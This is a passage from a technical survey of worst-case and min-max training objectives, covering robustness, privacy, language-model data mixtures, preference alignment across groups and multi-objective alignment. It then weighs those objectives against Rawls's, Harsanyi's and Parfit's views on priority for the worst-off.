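In another test, the attacks were $\ell_\infty$ changes and small rotations or shifts of the image. On CIFAR10, average training reached a mean accuracy of 73.0% over the two attacks, while the two specialist networks averaged 76.8%, each tested on its own attack. Tramèr and Boneh point out that a rotated image has black pixels at its edges, so a simple rule could detect it and pass it to the right specialist. This combination would match the specialists' average, so developers willing to run two networks could avoid at least those 3.8 points of the shortfall.

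Training a model to withstand each attack separately does not guarantee that it will withstand them combined. Its average loss on a mixture of patient groups cannot exceed its loss on the worst group, but this limit does not extend to an image with both a small rotation and a small $\ell_\infty$ change, which is a new kind of input. Combining these two attacks cut accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

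These experiments date from 2019 and 2020 and use small images, so they are better evidence of how the harm arises than of how well current defences work.

### Classes under attack

Accuracy per attack can still hide a trade-off between classes, such as cats and cars. A simple example shows how attacks can make it larger. Suppose a network gives each picture a score and answers "cat" if the score is above a threshold. Cat scores are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and car scores with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5. The classes are equally common, and an attack can move any score by 0.5 in the wrong direction. Choosing the threshold to minimise the average error or the larger class error gives these results:

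| | Objective | Error on cats | Error on cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Average | 12.1% | 4.8% |
| No attack | Min-max | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Attack | Average | 35.2% | 10.8% |
| Attack | Min-max | 25.2% | 25.2% |

Under the average objective, the attack widens the gap in error between cats and cars from 7 points to 24, because cat scores are more spread out and more of them lie close to the threshold. Min-max training then lowers the error on cats by 10 points and raises the error on cars by 14.

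With these scores, any threshold change that helps cats hurts cars. But a network with better features could separate the scores further and lower both errors. So a rise in a real network's robust accuracy on its worst class and a fall on another doesn't prove that the classes must conflict. Without attacks, the trade-off can be small, as in Mohri and colleagues' clothing experiment.

### Worst-group training with privacy noise

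Differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the trained model, can undo the extra weight that min-max training gives a small group. The usual training method shortens any case's gradient that is longer than a set threshold (clipping), then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients.

Suppose the clipping threshold is 1 and a patient in a small group has a gradient of length 0.8. Min-max training multiplies the gradient by 10 because the model does badly on that group. Clipping then cuts it from 8 to 1, so the patient's influence grows by only a quarter and the group is neglected despite its high weight.

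*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) avoids this by sampling more cases from groups with high weights instead of lengthening their gradients. A group with 30% of the weight supplies 30% of each batch. Sampling the same few people more often would weaken their privacy, so the method also adjusts each group's clipping threshold to keep the privacy guarantee the same.

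They report substantially higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods, with no loss of average accuracy. This suggests that some of the small groups' disadvantage under those methods was avoidable. A particular group could still have been harmed, however, because gains in other groups could keep the average unchanged.

Some of the disadvantage will remain under any method of this type. A privacy guarantee limits each person's influence, so a group's total influence depends on its size. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues note that larger groups can overwhelm an extremely small one. Changing the group weights cannot remove this conflict between the small group's accuracy and its members' privacy.

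Noise also makes it harder to identify the worst-off group. The method adds the same amount of noise to each group's total loss, then divides by the number of cases sampled from that group, which is proportional to the group's size. A group with a hundredth as many people therefore has 100 times as much noise in its mean loss. A small group can look worst-off by chance, so that training gives it more weight and the others less, or it can look well served when it is not.

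## Worst-case objectives in language model training

Developers train a single language model on different kinds of text, for people who want different answers, and towards goals such as accuracy, brevity and safety. Min-max training can treat each kind of text, set of people or goal as a group.

### Text domains

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, and developers must decide how much of each kind to include. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used min-max training to choose the mixture for The Pile, a public collection of 22 domains that include web pages, legal texts and computer code. Their method has three steps:

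1. Train a small reference model on the collection's default mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO on each domain's excess loss. Average the domain weights over all training steps.
3. Discard the proxy and train a large model in the ordinary way on text sampled in those proportions.

The excess loss is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's, so the second step solves

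$$\min_\theta \max_i \big[L_i(\theta) - L_i^{\text{ref}}\big].$$

Like regret, this discounts domains that are simply hard to predict, but one shared reference model replaces the best model for each domain.

Xie and colleagues used 280-million-parameter models to choose the data mixture, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on it. The share of general web pages rose from 11% to 61%, while biomedical papers fell from 11% to 0.5%. Loss still fell in all 22 domains, and the highest domain loss fell from 1.71 to 1.46, so the default mixture had left every domain worse off than necessary. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text needs few examples, and that training on the text in between helps the model with other text.

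The proxy itself, which they trained directly on the min-max objective, did much less well:

| Model | Highest domain loss | Average domain loss | Domains better than default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million, default mixture | 2.39 | 2.32 | – |
| 280 million, proxy | 2.33 | 2.27 | 19 of 22 |
| 280 million, new mixture | 2.19 | 2.13 | 22 of 22 |
| 1 billion, default mixture | 1.94 | 1.87 | – |
| 1 billion, proxy | 2.11 | 2.02 | 0 of 22 |
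| 1 billion, new mixture | 1.92 | 1.83 | 19 of 22 |

At 1 billion parameters, min-max training helped no domain, so a conflict between domains cannot explain the result. Xie and colleagues suspect that multiplying a domain's loss by its weight works less well than sampling more text from that domain. They still got a better model when they used the proxy model's domain weights for sampling. Min-max training may therefore be more useful for choosing data than for training the final model.

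### Scheduling domains during training

A fixed mixture cannot respond if one domain starts to get worse. When Chen and colleagues adjusted the weights during training, noise, a loss spike and mismatched loss scales misled group DRO, as described earlier. They call these problems worst-case misjudgment, spike hijacking and misplaced protection, and their own scheduler fixes each one separately:

- For worst-case misjudgment, the scheduler uses a softmax of each domain's recent progress and raises the temperature when the leading score is less than four standard errors above zero. The shares then stay closer to equal.
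- For spike hijacking, it limits each reading to within a factor of about 1.65 of the median of the previous five.
- For misplaced protection, it compares each domain with its own best level so far, and can at most double the share of one that has slipped back.

The table averages two benchmarks per domain, with scores in percent:

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before this training | 15.1 | 15.7 | 42.7 |
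| Each specialist on its own domain | 24.4 | 22.5 | 48.0 |
| Small model, fixed mixture | 23.3 | 21.4 | 46.7 |
| Small model, group DRO | 24.3 | 22.7 | 48.7 |
| Small model, all three fixes | 26.4 | 23.4 | 48.9 |

Even without the fixes, group DRO beat the fixed mixture on all six benchmarks. Part of this gain may come from the sampling, since instruction-following prompts made up 52% of the fixed mixture but only 20% of the prompts under group DRO. With the fixes, the small model also beat the specialists on all six, so the results show little sign of a true conflict between the domains.

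The worst-case part of the new method seems to have contributed little. When Chen and colleagues removed the protection for domains that had slipped back, the average over the six benchmarks changed by less than 0.1 points. Removing the noise threshold lowered the average by 0.6 points, and removing the limit on spikes by 0.3. These comparisons come from single runs of one 3-billion-parameter model, but they suggest that steadier weights mattered more than extra help for the worst domain.

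### People with different preferences

After learning from text, a language model is usually trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers with a higher predicted reward. With a single reward model, the majority's preferences dominate. If 80% of people prefer a detailed answer and 20% a short one, the reward model scores detailed answers higher, and everyone gets detailed answers.

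Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward model $r_u$ to each group $u$ and train the language model $\pi$ to maximise the lowest average reward:

$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\,[r_u(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the model's answer. The last term penalises moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If nobody knows who belongs to which group, the method assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits the reward models, and repeats. Each round of training raises the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest, so the method uses the hard maximum.

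They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model with three pairs of groups, using GPT-4 to simulate the people. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's:

| Training | Pair 1: A | Pair 1: B | Pair 2: A | Pair 2: B | Pair 3: A | Pair 3: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, ten A users per B user | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |
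| One reward, equal numbers | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Max-min | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |

When A users outnumbered B users ten to one, ordinary RLHF with a single reward gave the minority answers that suited it less than the original model's. Max-min training raised the minority's scores by 10 to 15 points without lowering the majority's. At some other ratios, the majority scored up to 1.1 points higher with a single reward than with max-min training.

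These figures probably overstate the benefit. Chakraborty and colleagues describe an even split of users when they learn the separate reward models, so the second row is the fairer comparison. In that row, the minority gained 2 to 8 points. With only 50 test prompts, each figure also has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The experiment therefore shows no clear loss for the majority, but it could easily have missed a loss of several points.

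A second method, group robust preference optimisation, needs no reward model. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, build on direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. The loss on one comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

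where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. Ramesh and colleagues average this loss within each group and minimise the largest average, with weights that grow exponentially as in group DRO.

They also add the group's name to the prompt. This removes one source of true conflict, because the model can give different groups different answers to the same question. It also requires developers to know a user's group when the model answers.

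Ramesh and colleagues' main test used a 2-billion-parameter model and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Worst-case training lowered the highest loss of any country and narrowed the gap between the best and worst, but this doesn't show that the other countries did as well as before. Ramesh and colleagues warn that the objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they propose one between the average and the worst case. In the training data, each country's most common answer was the preferred one, so people who gave other answers had no influence.

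### Later work on preferences

Later papers examine more closely how averaging affects minorities. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, describes how stronger optimisation can concentrate a model's answers on a few that the reward model favours, which amplifies majority views. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) shows theoretically that maximising mean utility can leave a subgroup's needs unmet even when the feedback budget could meet everyone's. In that case, suitable weights remove the harm to the subgroup.

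*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) proves a bound on lost welfare that holds for all groups at once, instead of only the worst-off. The bound is tighter for a group whose members largely agree, even if other groups are divided. If a group's members disagree, any single way of answering leaves some of them dissatisfied, and the group's average does not show this.

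Developers can also stop relying on one model to serve everyone. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) finds that many individual models give almost no weight to at least one group, and that access to several providers greatly improves coverage of the worst-served user. *MPO* (2025) shows that max-min RLHF is closely related to training on a weighted sum of rewards. Because both approaches have practical limitations, it proposes combining preferences after training. These alternatives avoid some conflicts within a single model, but they don't help when everyone must receive the same answer.

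### Nine ways of combining goals

Goals differ from groups of people in that every answer gets a score on each of them. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, compared nine ways of combining such scores:

| Method | How it combines the goals |
|---|---|
| Linear | Adds the rewards with fixed, equal weights |
| Dynamic | Adds them with weights that change during training |
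| Lagrangian | Gives more weight to goals that miss a set limit |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | Uses a smooth maximum of the shortfalls |
| PAMA | Finds reward weights by solving a shortest-mixture problem |
| MGDA | Follows the shortest mixture of the goals' gradients |
| GradNorm | Balances the sizes of the gradients |
| Nash-MTL | Treats the goals as parties to a bargain over each step |
| FAMO | Adjusts the weights so that goals improve at similar rates |

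The main dataset was MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and each answer received three rewards of 0 or 1. Accuracy requires the right final answer, clarity requires visible steps, and conciseness requires an answer shorter than the average length of all training answers so far. This average falls as the answers get shorter, so the pressure to shorten them continues throughout training.

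Lu and Jiang define a goal as suffering interference if it falls from its peak by more than the usual noise and by more than 15% of its range during training, and at least one other goal improves after that peak. A goal can therefore suffer interference and still end well above its starting level.

### The covariance rule

Lu and Jiang also derive a rule for whether the next training step will help a goal. Let $s(y)$ be the combined score of answer $y$, and $r_m(y)$ its reward on goal $m$. An idealised step of size $\eta$ multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta s(y)}$ and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. For small $\eta$, the new probability is approximately

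$$p(y)\,\big[1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar s)\big],$$

where $\bar s$ is the average score. Multiplying by $r_m(y)$ and summing over all answers gives the change in the goal's average reward:

$$\Delta\, \mathbb{E}[r_m] \approx \eta\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s).$$

Performance on a goal improves if the answers with high combined scores tend to do well on it, and gets worse if they tend to do badly.

Lu and Jiang illustrate the rule with a model that has only two possible outputs, one good and one bad for goal $m$. If the bad output has probability $p$, the covariance is

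$$p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{bad}})\,(s_{\text{good}} - s_{\text{bad}}).$$

The covariance between a criterion and the combined score is negative whenever the output that does worse on that criterion has the higher combined score. Suppose one answer is correct but long and unclear, and the other is wrong but short and clear. With equal weights on accuracy, brevity and clarity, their combined scores are 1/3 and 2/3. If each answer has a probability of one half, the covariance for accuracy is −0.083, and a step of size 0.3 lowers accuracy from 0.50 to about 0.475. Further steps bring accuracy towards zero.

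This need not be a true conflict. Suppose the model also gives a 1% probability to an answer that is correct, short and clear, and splits the rest equally between the first two. In the same idealised training, accuracy falls from 0.505 to 0.22 after 20 steps because the short wrong answer gains probability first. It then recovers to 0.89 by step 60, as the best answer becomes the most likely. If the best answer started with a probability of zero, this training could never raise it.

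On real data, the rule explains some declines but not others. In an instruction-following test, the helpfulness reward had a negative covariance with the combined score on about 42% of prompts, and the reward ended slightly below its starting level. On MATH-500, the covariance for accuracy was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts, yet accuracy fell sharply from its peak. Lu and Jiang note that the rule describes only one small step. They suggest that training can also stall near solutions that favour the easy goals, especially if the model assigns little probability to the best answer.

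### Averaging also sacrifices goals

Lu and Jiang ran the nine methods and one of their own on three models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. On MATH-500, 19 of the 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy was the goal that fell every time. To check whether reinforcement learning alone caused the drop, they also trained one of the models on each goal separately:

| Goal in training | Final accuracy | Answer length (tokens) |
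|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 113 |

Training on accuracy alone lost 0.06 from its peak, while training on all three goals lost 0.14, so most of the drop came from combining them. Equal weighting is a form of the average objective, so sacrificing one goal for others is not unique to min-max training. A developer who replaces a worst-case objective with a plain average may only change which goal gets worse.

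Smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation, which uses a smooth maximum, did not remove the problem either. Its final accuracy was 0.44, higher than with equal weights but at least 0.10 below its peak. It preserved more accuracy partly by giving up brevity, as its answers were three to four times as long as those from Lu and Jiang's own method, which reached 0.42. On a second model, clarity also fell by 0.08 from its peak.

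The method failed completely on the instruction-following data, where the model ended up giving one-token answers. These scored perfectly for conciseness, zero for helpfulness and 0.24 for following instructions, whereas the original model had scored about 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.5 for following instructions. An exact min-max solution over these average scores could not have left any goal at zero, because the original model's lowest score was higher than that. The collapse must therefore come from the training or from how the method combined the scores. Lu and Jiang's general set-up combines rewards for each answer separately, whereas a smooth maximum over groups combines averages, so their result may not apply to every use of smoothing.

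Accuracy fell by 0.42 from its peak with MGDA, which uses the shortest weighted average of the goals' gradients. Checking the gradients for conflict would not have given much warning, because the cosines between them were mostly zero or positive. The drop may have occurred because, when gradients are at right angles, MGDA weights each one in inverse proportion to its squared length, so a goal that still has a large gradient gets little weight.

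Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises a goal's weight when its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. With their highest target, average accuracy over three runs rose from 0.358 to 0.435, but answers grew from 116 to 189 tokens and conciseness fell from 0.96 to 0.86. COVER did not prevent a faster collapse on a summarisation task, where summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 and the score for covering the reference summary fell from 0.24 to 0.05 with or without the method.

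### How much depends on the model

Eighteen of the 19 runs with interference came from two models in the Qwen2.5 family. On Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model of similar size, eight of the ten methods improved all three goals. Of the other two, equal weights caused interference and PAMA failed to learn. The goals therefore do not have to conflict, although this does not prove that the older models could have met all three.

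Size alone does not explain the difference, because results also varied among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each tested with a single method. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B. It rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B, which was tested with the same method and problems as Qwen2.5-7B.

Most of the models in these experiments on domains, preferences and goals had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest that Xie and colleagues or Lu and Jiang trained had 8 billion. Gains and losses at this scale may not carry over to much larger models. Qwen3 improved on every goal at both sizes, but Xie and colleagues' min-max proxy beat the default mixture in 19 domains at 280 million parameters and in none at 1 billion. Developers can test their own model by training it briefly on each goal alone and comparing those results with the combined run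 throughout training, since the final scores would not show that a goal had peaked early and then declined.

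## Deciding whether the trade is justified

Better training can remove overshoot and neglect, but it cannot resolve a true conflict between groups. Once every remaining change that helps one group hurts another, someone has to decide how much the other groups may lose to help the worst-off one.

Suppose the developers of a model for three equally large groups have narrowed the choice to two candidates:

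| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.233 | 0.50 |
| Model Q | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.427 | 0.48 |

Neither model dominates the other. Developers who follow the min-max objective choose Q, and those who follow the average objective choose P. If the losses are error rates and each group has 1,000 people, Q makes 20 fewer errors in group 1 and 600 more in the other two groups, or 30 extra errors for each one it prevents. Real trades can be much milder. In the last step of Martinez and colleagues' skin-lesion experiment, the average loss rose by about one unit for each unit cut from the worst-off group's loss, compared with almost ten in the move from P to Q.

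The smooth maximum can favour either model. The two models tie when

$$e^{0.50/\delta} + 2e^{0.10/\delta} = e^{0.48/\delta} + 2e^{0.40/\delta},$$

which happens at a temperature $\delta$ of about 0.054. Above that P has the lower smooth maximum, and below it Q does. Whoever sets the temperature is therefore setting an exchange rate between groups, perhaps without realising it.

If one group's loss is $d$ higher than another's, the softmax weights make a small change in its loss count $e^{d/\delta}$ times as much. Developers can therefore choose the temperature $\delta$ by deciding what trade they would accept. Suppose one group's loss is 0.1 higher than another's, and they would accept up to $k$ units of extra loss for the better-off group to spare the worse-off group one unit. The matching temperature is $\delta = 0.1/\ln k$. Setting $k = 3$ gives $\delta = 0.091$ and leads to P, while $k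 = 10$ gives $\delta = 0.043$ and leads to Q.

If developers can pick one of the two models at random for each case, they can compromise between them. At $\delta = 0.091$, the best mixture uses Q for 28% of cases, with losses of 0.494, 0.185 and 0.185. At that exchange rate, moving towards Q is worthwhile only up to this point.

### Rawls's case for the worst-off

The best-known argument for putting the worst-off first is in *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999; first edition 1971). Under its difference principle, social and economic inequalities are just only if they bring the greatest expected benefit to the least advantaged. For example, entrepreneurs may have better prospects than unskilled workers if lowering the entrepreneurs' prospects would leave the workers even worse off. Equal basic liberties take priority over this principle, and positions must be open to everyone under fair equality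 of opportunity.

Rawls begins with the fact that people do not deserve the social position they are born into. He imagines them choosing principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or tastes, so that nobody can tailor the rules to their own advantage. He compares their situation to one that calls for the maximin rule, which is to choose the option with the best worst outcome. (For losses, this is min-max.) Rawls calls the rule "unusual" and lists three features of a situation that make it plausible:

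1. The people choosing cannot estimate the odds of the possible outcomes.
2. They care little about gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that they could hardly accept.

The choice between P and Q has none of these features. Developers know the group sizes, so anyone behind the veil could work out the odds of belonging to each group. Most people would care a great deal about cutting an error rate from 0.40 to 0.10. And if an error rate of 0.50 is unacceptable, 0.48 is hardly better. The second and third features fit the intensive care experiment more closely, since average training gave wrong predictions for most patients in the worst-off group.

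Rawls also gives an argument that does not depend on risk. *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls, 1974) calls the principle of fair distribution and the rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things". In the book, he argues that people in better positions should not be able to block improvements for those in the worst position. This suggests that the best case for Q is that groups 2 and 3 do better than group 1 even under Q, and could keep their low losses under P only by leaving a worse-off group with more loss than necessary.

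Rawls himself raises the objection that it seems extraordinary for the justice of a billion-dollar gain for the better-off to depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He replies that such cases cannot arise in practice. In a society with equal liberties, fair opportunities and a competitive economy, the advantages of the better-off help to pay for things like training people, which benefit others too, and extreme inequalities do not last. But no such institutions connect the groups in a dataset, so developers may well face a choice like the one between P and Q, and Rawls's reply does not answer the objection to min-max training.

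### When helping the worst-off helps others too

The conflict would matter less if raising the lowest position usually raised the others. Mandle and Reidy (2015), in *Close-knitness*, trace this idea to Rawls's early requirement that inequalities be to "everyone's advantage". Rawls later separated two conditions:

- Positions are chain-connected if any gain for the best-off that also raises the lowest position raises all those in between.
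- Positions are close-knit if no position can rise or fall without every other position rising or falling as well, though not necessarily in the same direction.

Chain connection does not help groups 2 and 3, because it concerns changes that benefit the best-off, but moving from P to Q takes from them. Rawls accepts that such changes can be necessary when an existing arrangement is unjust.

Close-knitness fails in cases of neglect, because developers could lower group C's loss in the earlier example without affecting A or B. For such cases Rawls offers a "lexical" version of his principle, which is leximin, citing a note in Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. Rawls doubted that anyone would need it, because he thought that when the better-off stand to gain a lot, there is surely some way to share the gain with the worse-off. Taxes can share income this way, but developers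 cannot transfer accuracy from C to A, so they need leximin or something like it.

Even when both conditions hold, the outcome can be worse than necessary. Chung (2022), in *Would Helping the Poor Benefit Everybody?*, shows this with graphs of three social groups. The same problem can arise for models. Suppose that, as developers increase some setting, the losses change as follows:

| Setting | Best-off group | Middle group | Worst-off group |
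|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| High | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Every group's loss changes at each step, and whenever the best-off and worst-off groups both gain, the middle group gains too. The low and high settings have the same largest loss, but the high setting is better for the other two groups. Developers who accept only small changes that raise no group's loss would never move from the low setting to the high one. The second stage of Cui and colleagues' method could have the same problem, because it raises no client's loss at any step.

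Leximin selects the high setting here, but between P and Q it selects Q, because their largest losses differ. One argument for choosing Q goes through an intermediate model with losses of 0.49, 0.40 and 0.10. Moving from P to this model affects only groups 1 and 2, and moving from it to Q affects only groups 1 and 3. In each step, group 1's loss falls by 0.01, the other group's loss rises by 0.30, and group 1 is still the worse off of the two. Anyone who gives the worse-off group absolute priority in every such two-group conflict, however small its gain, must therefore accept Q. The same argument would work with a hundred better-off groups instead of two.

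### Harsanyi's case for the average

The economist John Harsanyi rejected absolute priority for the worst-off. His 1975 paper *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* starts with a choice between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, with a tiny risk of a fatal crash. Someone who followed maximin would have to stay in New York, however small the risk and however good the job.

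Harsanyi's moral examples have the same structure. In one, a doctor has enough of an antibiotic to treat only one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. The difference principle favours the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. Harsanyi thinks the doctor should treat the otherwise healthy patient, who has far more to gain.

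Harsanyi also imagines someone choosing without knowing their own position, and used the idea before Rawls. But he assumes that this person has an equal chance of being anyone in society and wants the highest expected utility, where utility measures how well their preferences are met. They would therefore choose the arrangement with the highest average utility. If utility falls in proportion to loss, they would choose P, with an expected loss of 0.233, over Q, with 0.427.

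In his view, following maximin means acting as if one were almost certain to be the worst-off person. Someone who did not know their group would expect a lower loss from Q than from P only if their chance of being in group 1 were above 0.30/0.32, or about 94%, but the actual chance is one in three.

The average can also give results that are hard to accept. If group 1 had only 1% of the cases, minimising the average loss would allow its loss to rise by up to 99 units for each unit by which everyone else's loss fell. Harsanyi could reply that he averages utility, not loss, and that a severe loss may harm a person far more than several small ones. For instance, if a speech recogniser were useless at any error rate above 0.49, Q could have the higher average utility, because group 1 could use Q but not P. This reply depends on comparing utility between people. Harsanyi thinks such comparisons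 are possible, though often inaccurate, because the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences. Developers rarely know enough about their users to make them with confidence. Harsanyi recommends maximin as an approximation in practical work, partly because it depends less on detailed comparisons of utility.

Rawls answered the counterexamples in 1974 by saying that "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle", meaning that it does not govern how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi replied that the examples do not depend on scale, because a country must also decide whether scarce medical staff should go first to the patients who would benefit most or to the sickest, and that decision affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked how many people must be affected before a different set of moral principles applies.

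That question partly misses Rawls's point, because his limit concerns the type of institution, not the number of people. But national health policy could well count as part of society's major institutions, so the medical example is still a problem for him.

Philosophers still disagree about what people behind the veil would choose. Johan Gustafsson argues that they would reject the difference principle because it has counterintuitive results in certain examples. Chung (2021), in *On Choosing the Difference Principle Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that those examples do not support his conclusion. *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness* objects that Gustafsson assumes what is rational for one person is also rational for a group choosing together.

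### Does Rawls's principle cover a classifier?

Hashimoto and colleagues overstate the connection to Rawls when they call their worst-case training method a "direct instantiation" of his theory. Rawls wrote about the basic structure of society, meaning the constitution and the main economic and social arrangements, because these shape people's prospects from birth. He warned that his principles may not work for private associations, and thought it unlikely that they would be completely general.

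The autocomplete system that Hashimoto and colleagues tested is clearly not part of the basic structure. A model that helps decide who gets bail or medical care across a whole country comes much closer. But Rawls would put basic liberties first there, so the difference principle would be neither the only standard nor the first.

The group with the highest loss may also not be the one Rawls would consider worst off. Rawls compares people's prospects over a whole life, using an index of basic goods such as income and opportunity, while min-max training compares losses on a single task. In Mohri and colleagues' census experiment, the group with the lower accuracy was people with doctorates, who would probably not be the least advantaged by Rawls's measure. Agnostic training improved results for them and worsened results for everyone else.

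Developers can still borrow Rawls's idea as an analogy, but they need to explain why it suits their case. Hashimoto and colleagues have a separate, practical reason for protecting the worst-off group, which is to stop badly served users from leaving. That reason applies to a commercial product whether or not Rawls's theory does.

### Does loss measure welfare?

These arguments are all about how well people's lives go, and a group's loss may be a poor measure of that. Wilms and Heitz describe a more direct approach, which assigns a benefit or harm to each combination of decision and true outcome.

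In an invented example, a cancer test has an error rate of 10% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. A missed cancer does 20 units of harm, and a false alarm does 1.

| | False alarms | Missed cancers | Error rate | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 290 |
| Group 2 | 10 | 90 | 10% | 1,810 |

If the loss is the error rate, the two groups count as equally well off, even though group 2 suffers six times as much harm. Min-max training on this loss would therefore not prioritise group 2. Developers could weight each type of error by its harm before training, but the weights are moral judgements as well as medical ones, and patients may disagree about them.

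Group averages can also hide harm to individuals. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) identifies cases in which constraints meant to make a system fairer leave some subgroups significantly worse off. A rule that protects the worst-off group may not protect the worst-off people, who may belong to a group with a good average.

### Giving the worse-off priority without a veto

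The philosopher Derek Parfit's priority view lies between absolute priority and the plain average. It holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but that a large enough benefit to someone better off can still outweigh it. The weight of a benefit depends on how badly off people are in absolute terms, not how they compare with others.

For losses, developers can express this by minimising $\sum_g f(L_g)$, where $f$ rises more and more steeply. The shape of $f$ determines how much priority the worse-off get. If $f$ squares each loss, P is better because its total is 0.27, compared with 0.55 for Q. If $f$ uses a different power, Q becomes better only above a power of about 8.6, so only someone who gives the worse-off very strong priority would choose Q.

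The smooth maximum is a rule of this kind. Minimising it is the same as minimising $\sum_g e^{L_g/\delta}$, because taking the logarithm and multiplying by $\delta$ do not change the order of the models. Welfare economists use almost the same formula to judge how fairly a burden falls on a population. It is known as the Kolm–Pollak measure, after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak:

$$K_\delta = \delta \ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g=1}^{N} e^{L_g/\delta}\right) = S_\delta - \delta \ln N.$$

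The two formulas differ only by the constant $\delta \ln N$, so they rank models in the same order for a fixed set of groups. The Kolm–Pollak version is easier to interpret, because $K_\delta$ is the loss that, if every group had it, would be as bad as the actual unequal losses. At $\delta = 0.1$, it is 0.394 for P and 0.434 for Q. The difference between $K_\delta$ and the average loss, which is 0.160 for P and less than 0.01 for Q, measures how much worse the unequal distribution makes the outcome. P is still better at that temperature.

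Economists call $1/\delta$ the degree of aversion to inequality. They usually apply the measure to individuals or households. A developer who applies it to group averages treats everyone in a group as equally well served. If the groups differ in size, the developer can count people equally by replacing $1/N$ with each group's share of the cases, as in the weighted smooth maximum.

The priority view does not determine how strong the priority should be, so developers still have to choose $\delta$ and defend their choice. Also, at any fixed temperature, small gains for enough well-off groups can outweigh a serious loss for one badly off group. Leximin never allows this, but it requires choosing Q over P.

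### The levelling-down objection

Parfit also raised the levelling-down objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. That view implies that making the better-off worse off is an improvement in at least one respect, even when nobody gains. For example, abolishing public housing would remove any inequality in who gets it. Most defenders of equality avoid the objection by also valuing welfare.

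To see which training objectives it affects, add a model R with a loss of 0.50 for every group:

| Rule | P or Q? | P or R? |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | P | P |
| Lowest smooth maximum, δ = 0.1 | P | P |
| Min-max | Q | Tie |
| Leximin | Q | P |
| Smallest gap between groups | Q | R |

Developers who minimise the gap would choose R over P, even though R is no better for any group and much worse for two of them. They would even choose R over Q, which is better for all three groups. Under the min-max objective, R and P tie because both have a largest loss of 0.50. The objection is therefore much stronger against equalising errors than against min-max training, where developers can answer it completely by using leximin to break ties.

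*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, by Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell, explains why levelling down is so common in machine learning. If developers require equal recall, two groups can meet the requirement with 90% each or with 40% each. Developers usually pick the most accurate model that meets it. The way to equalise recall with the least loss of accuracy is to change the predictions that the model is least sure of, in both groups, since many of those are wrong anyway. This raises recall for the group with the lower rate and reduces it for the other.

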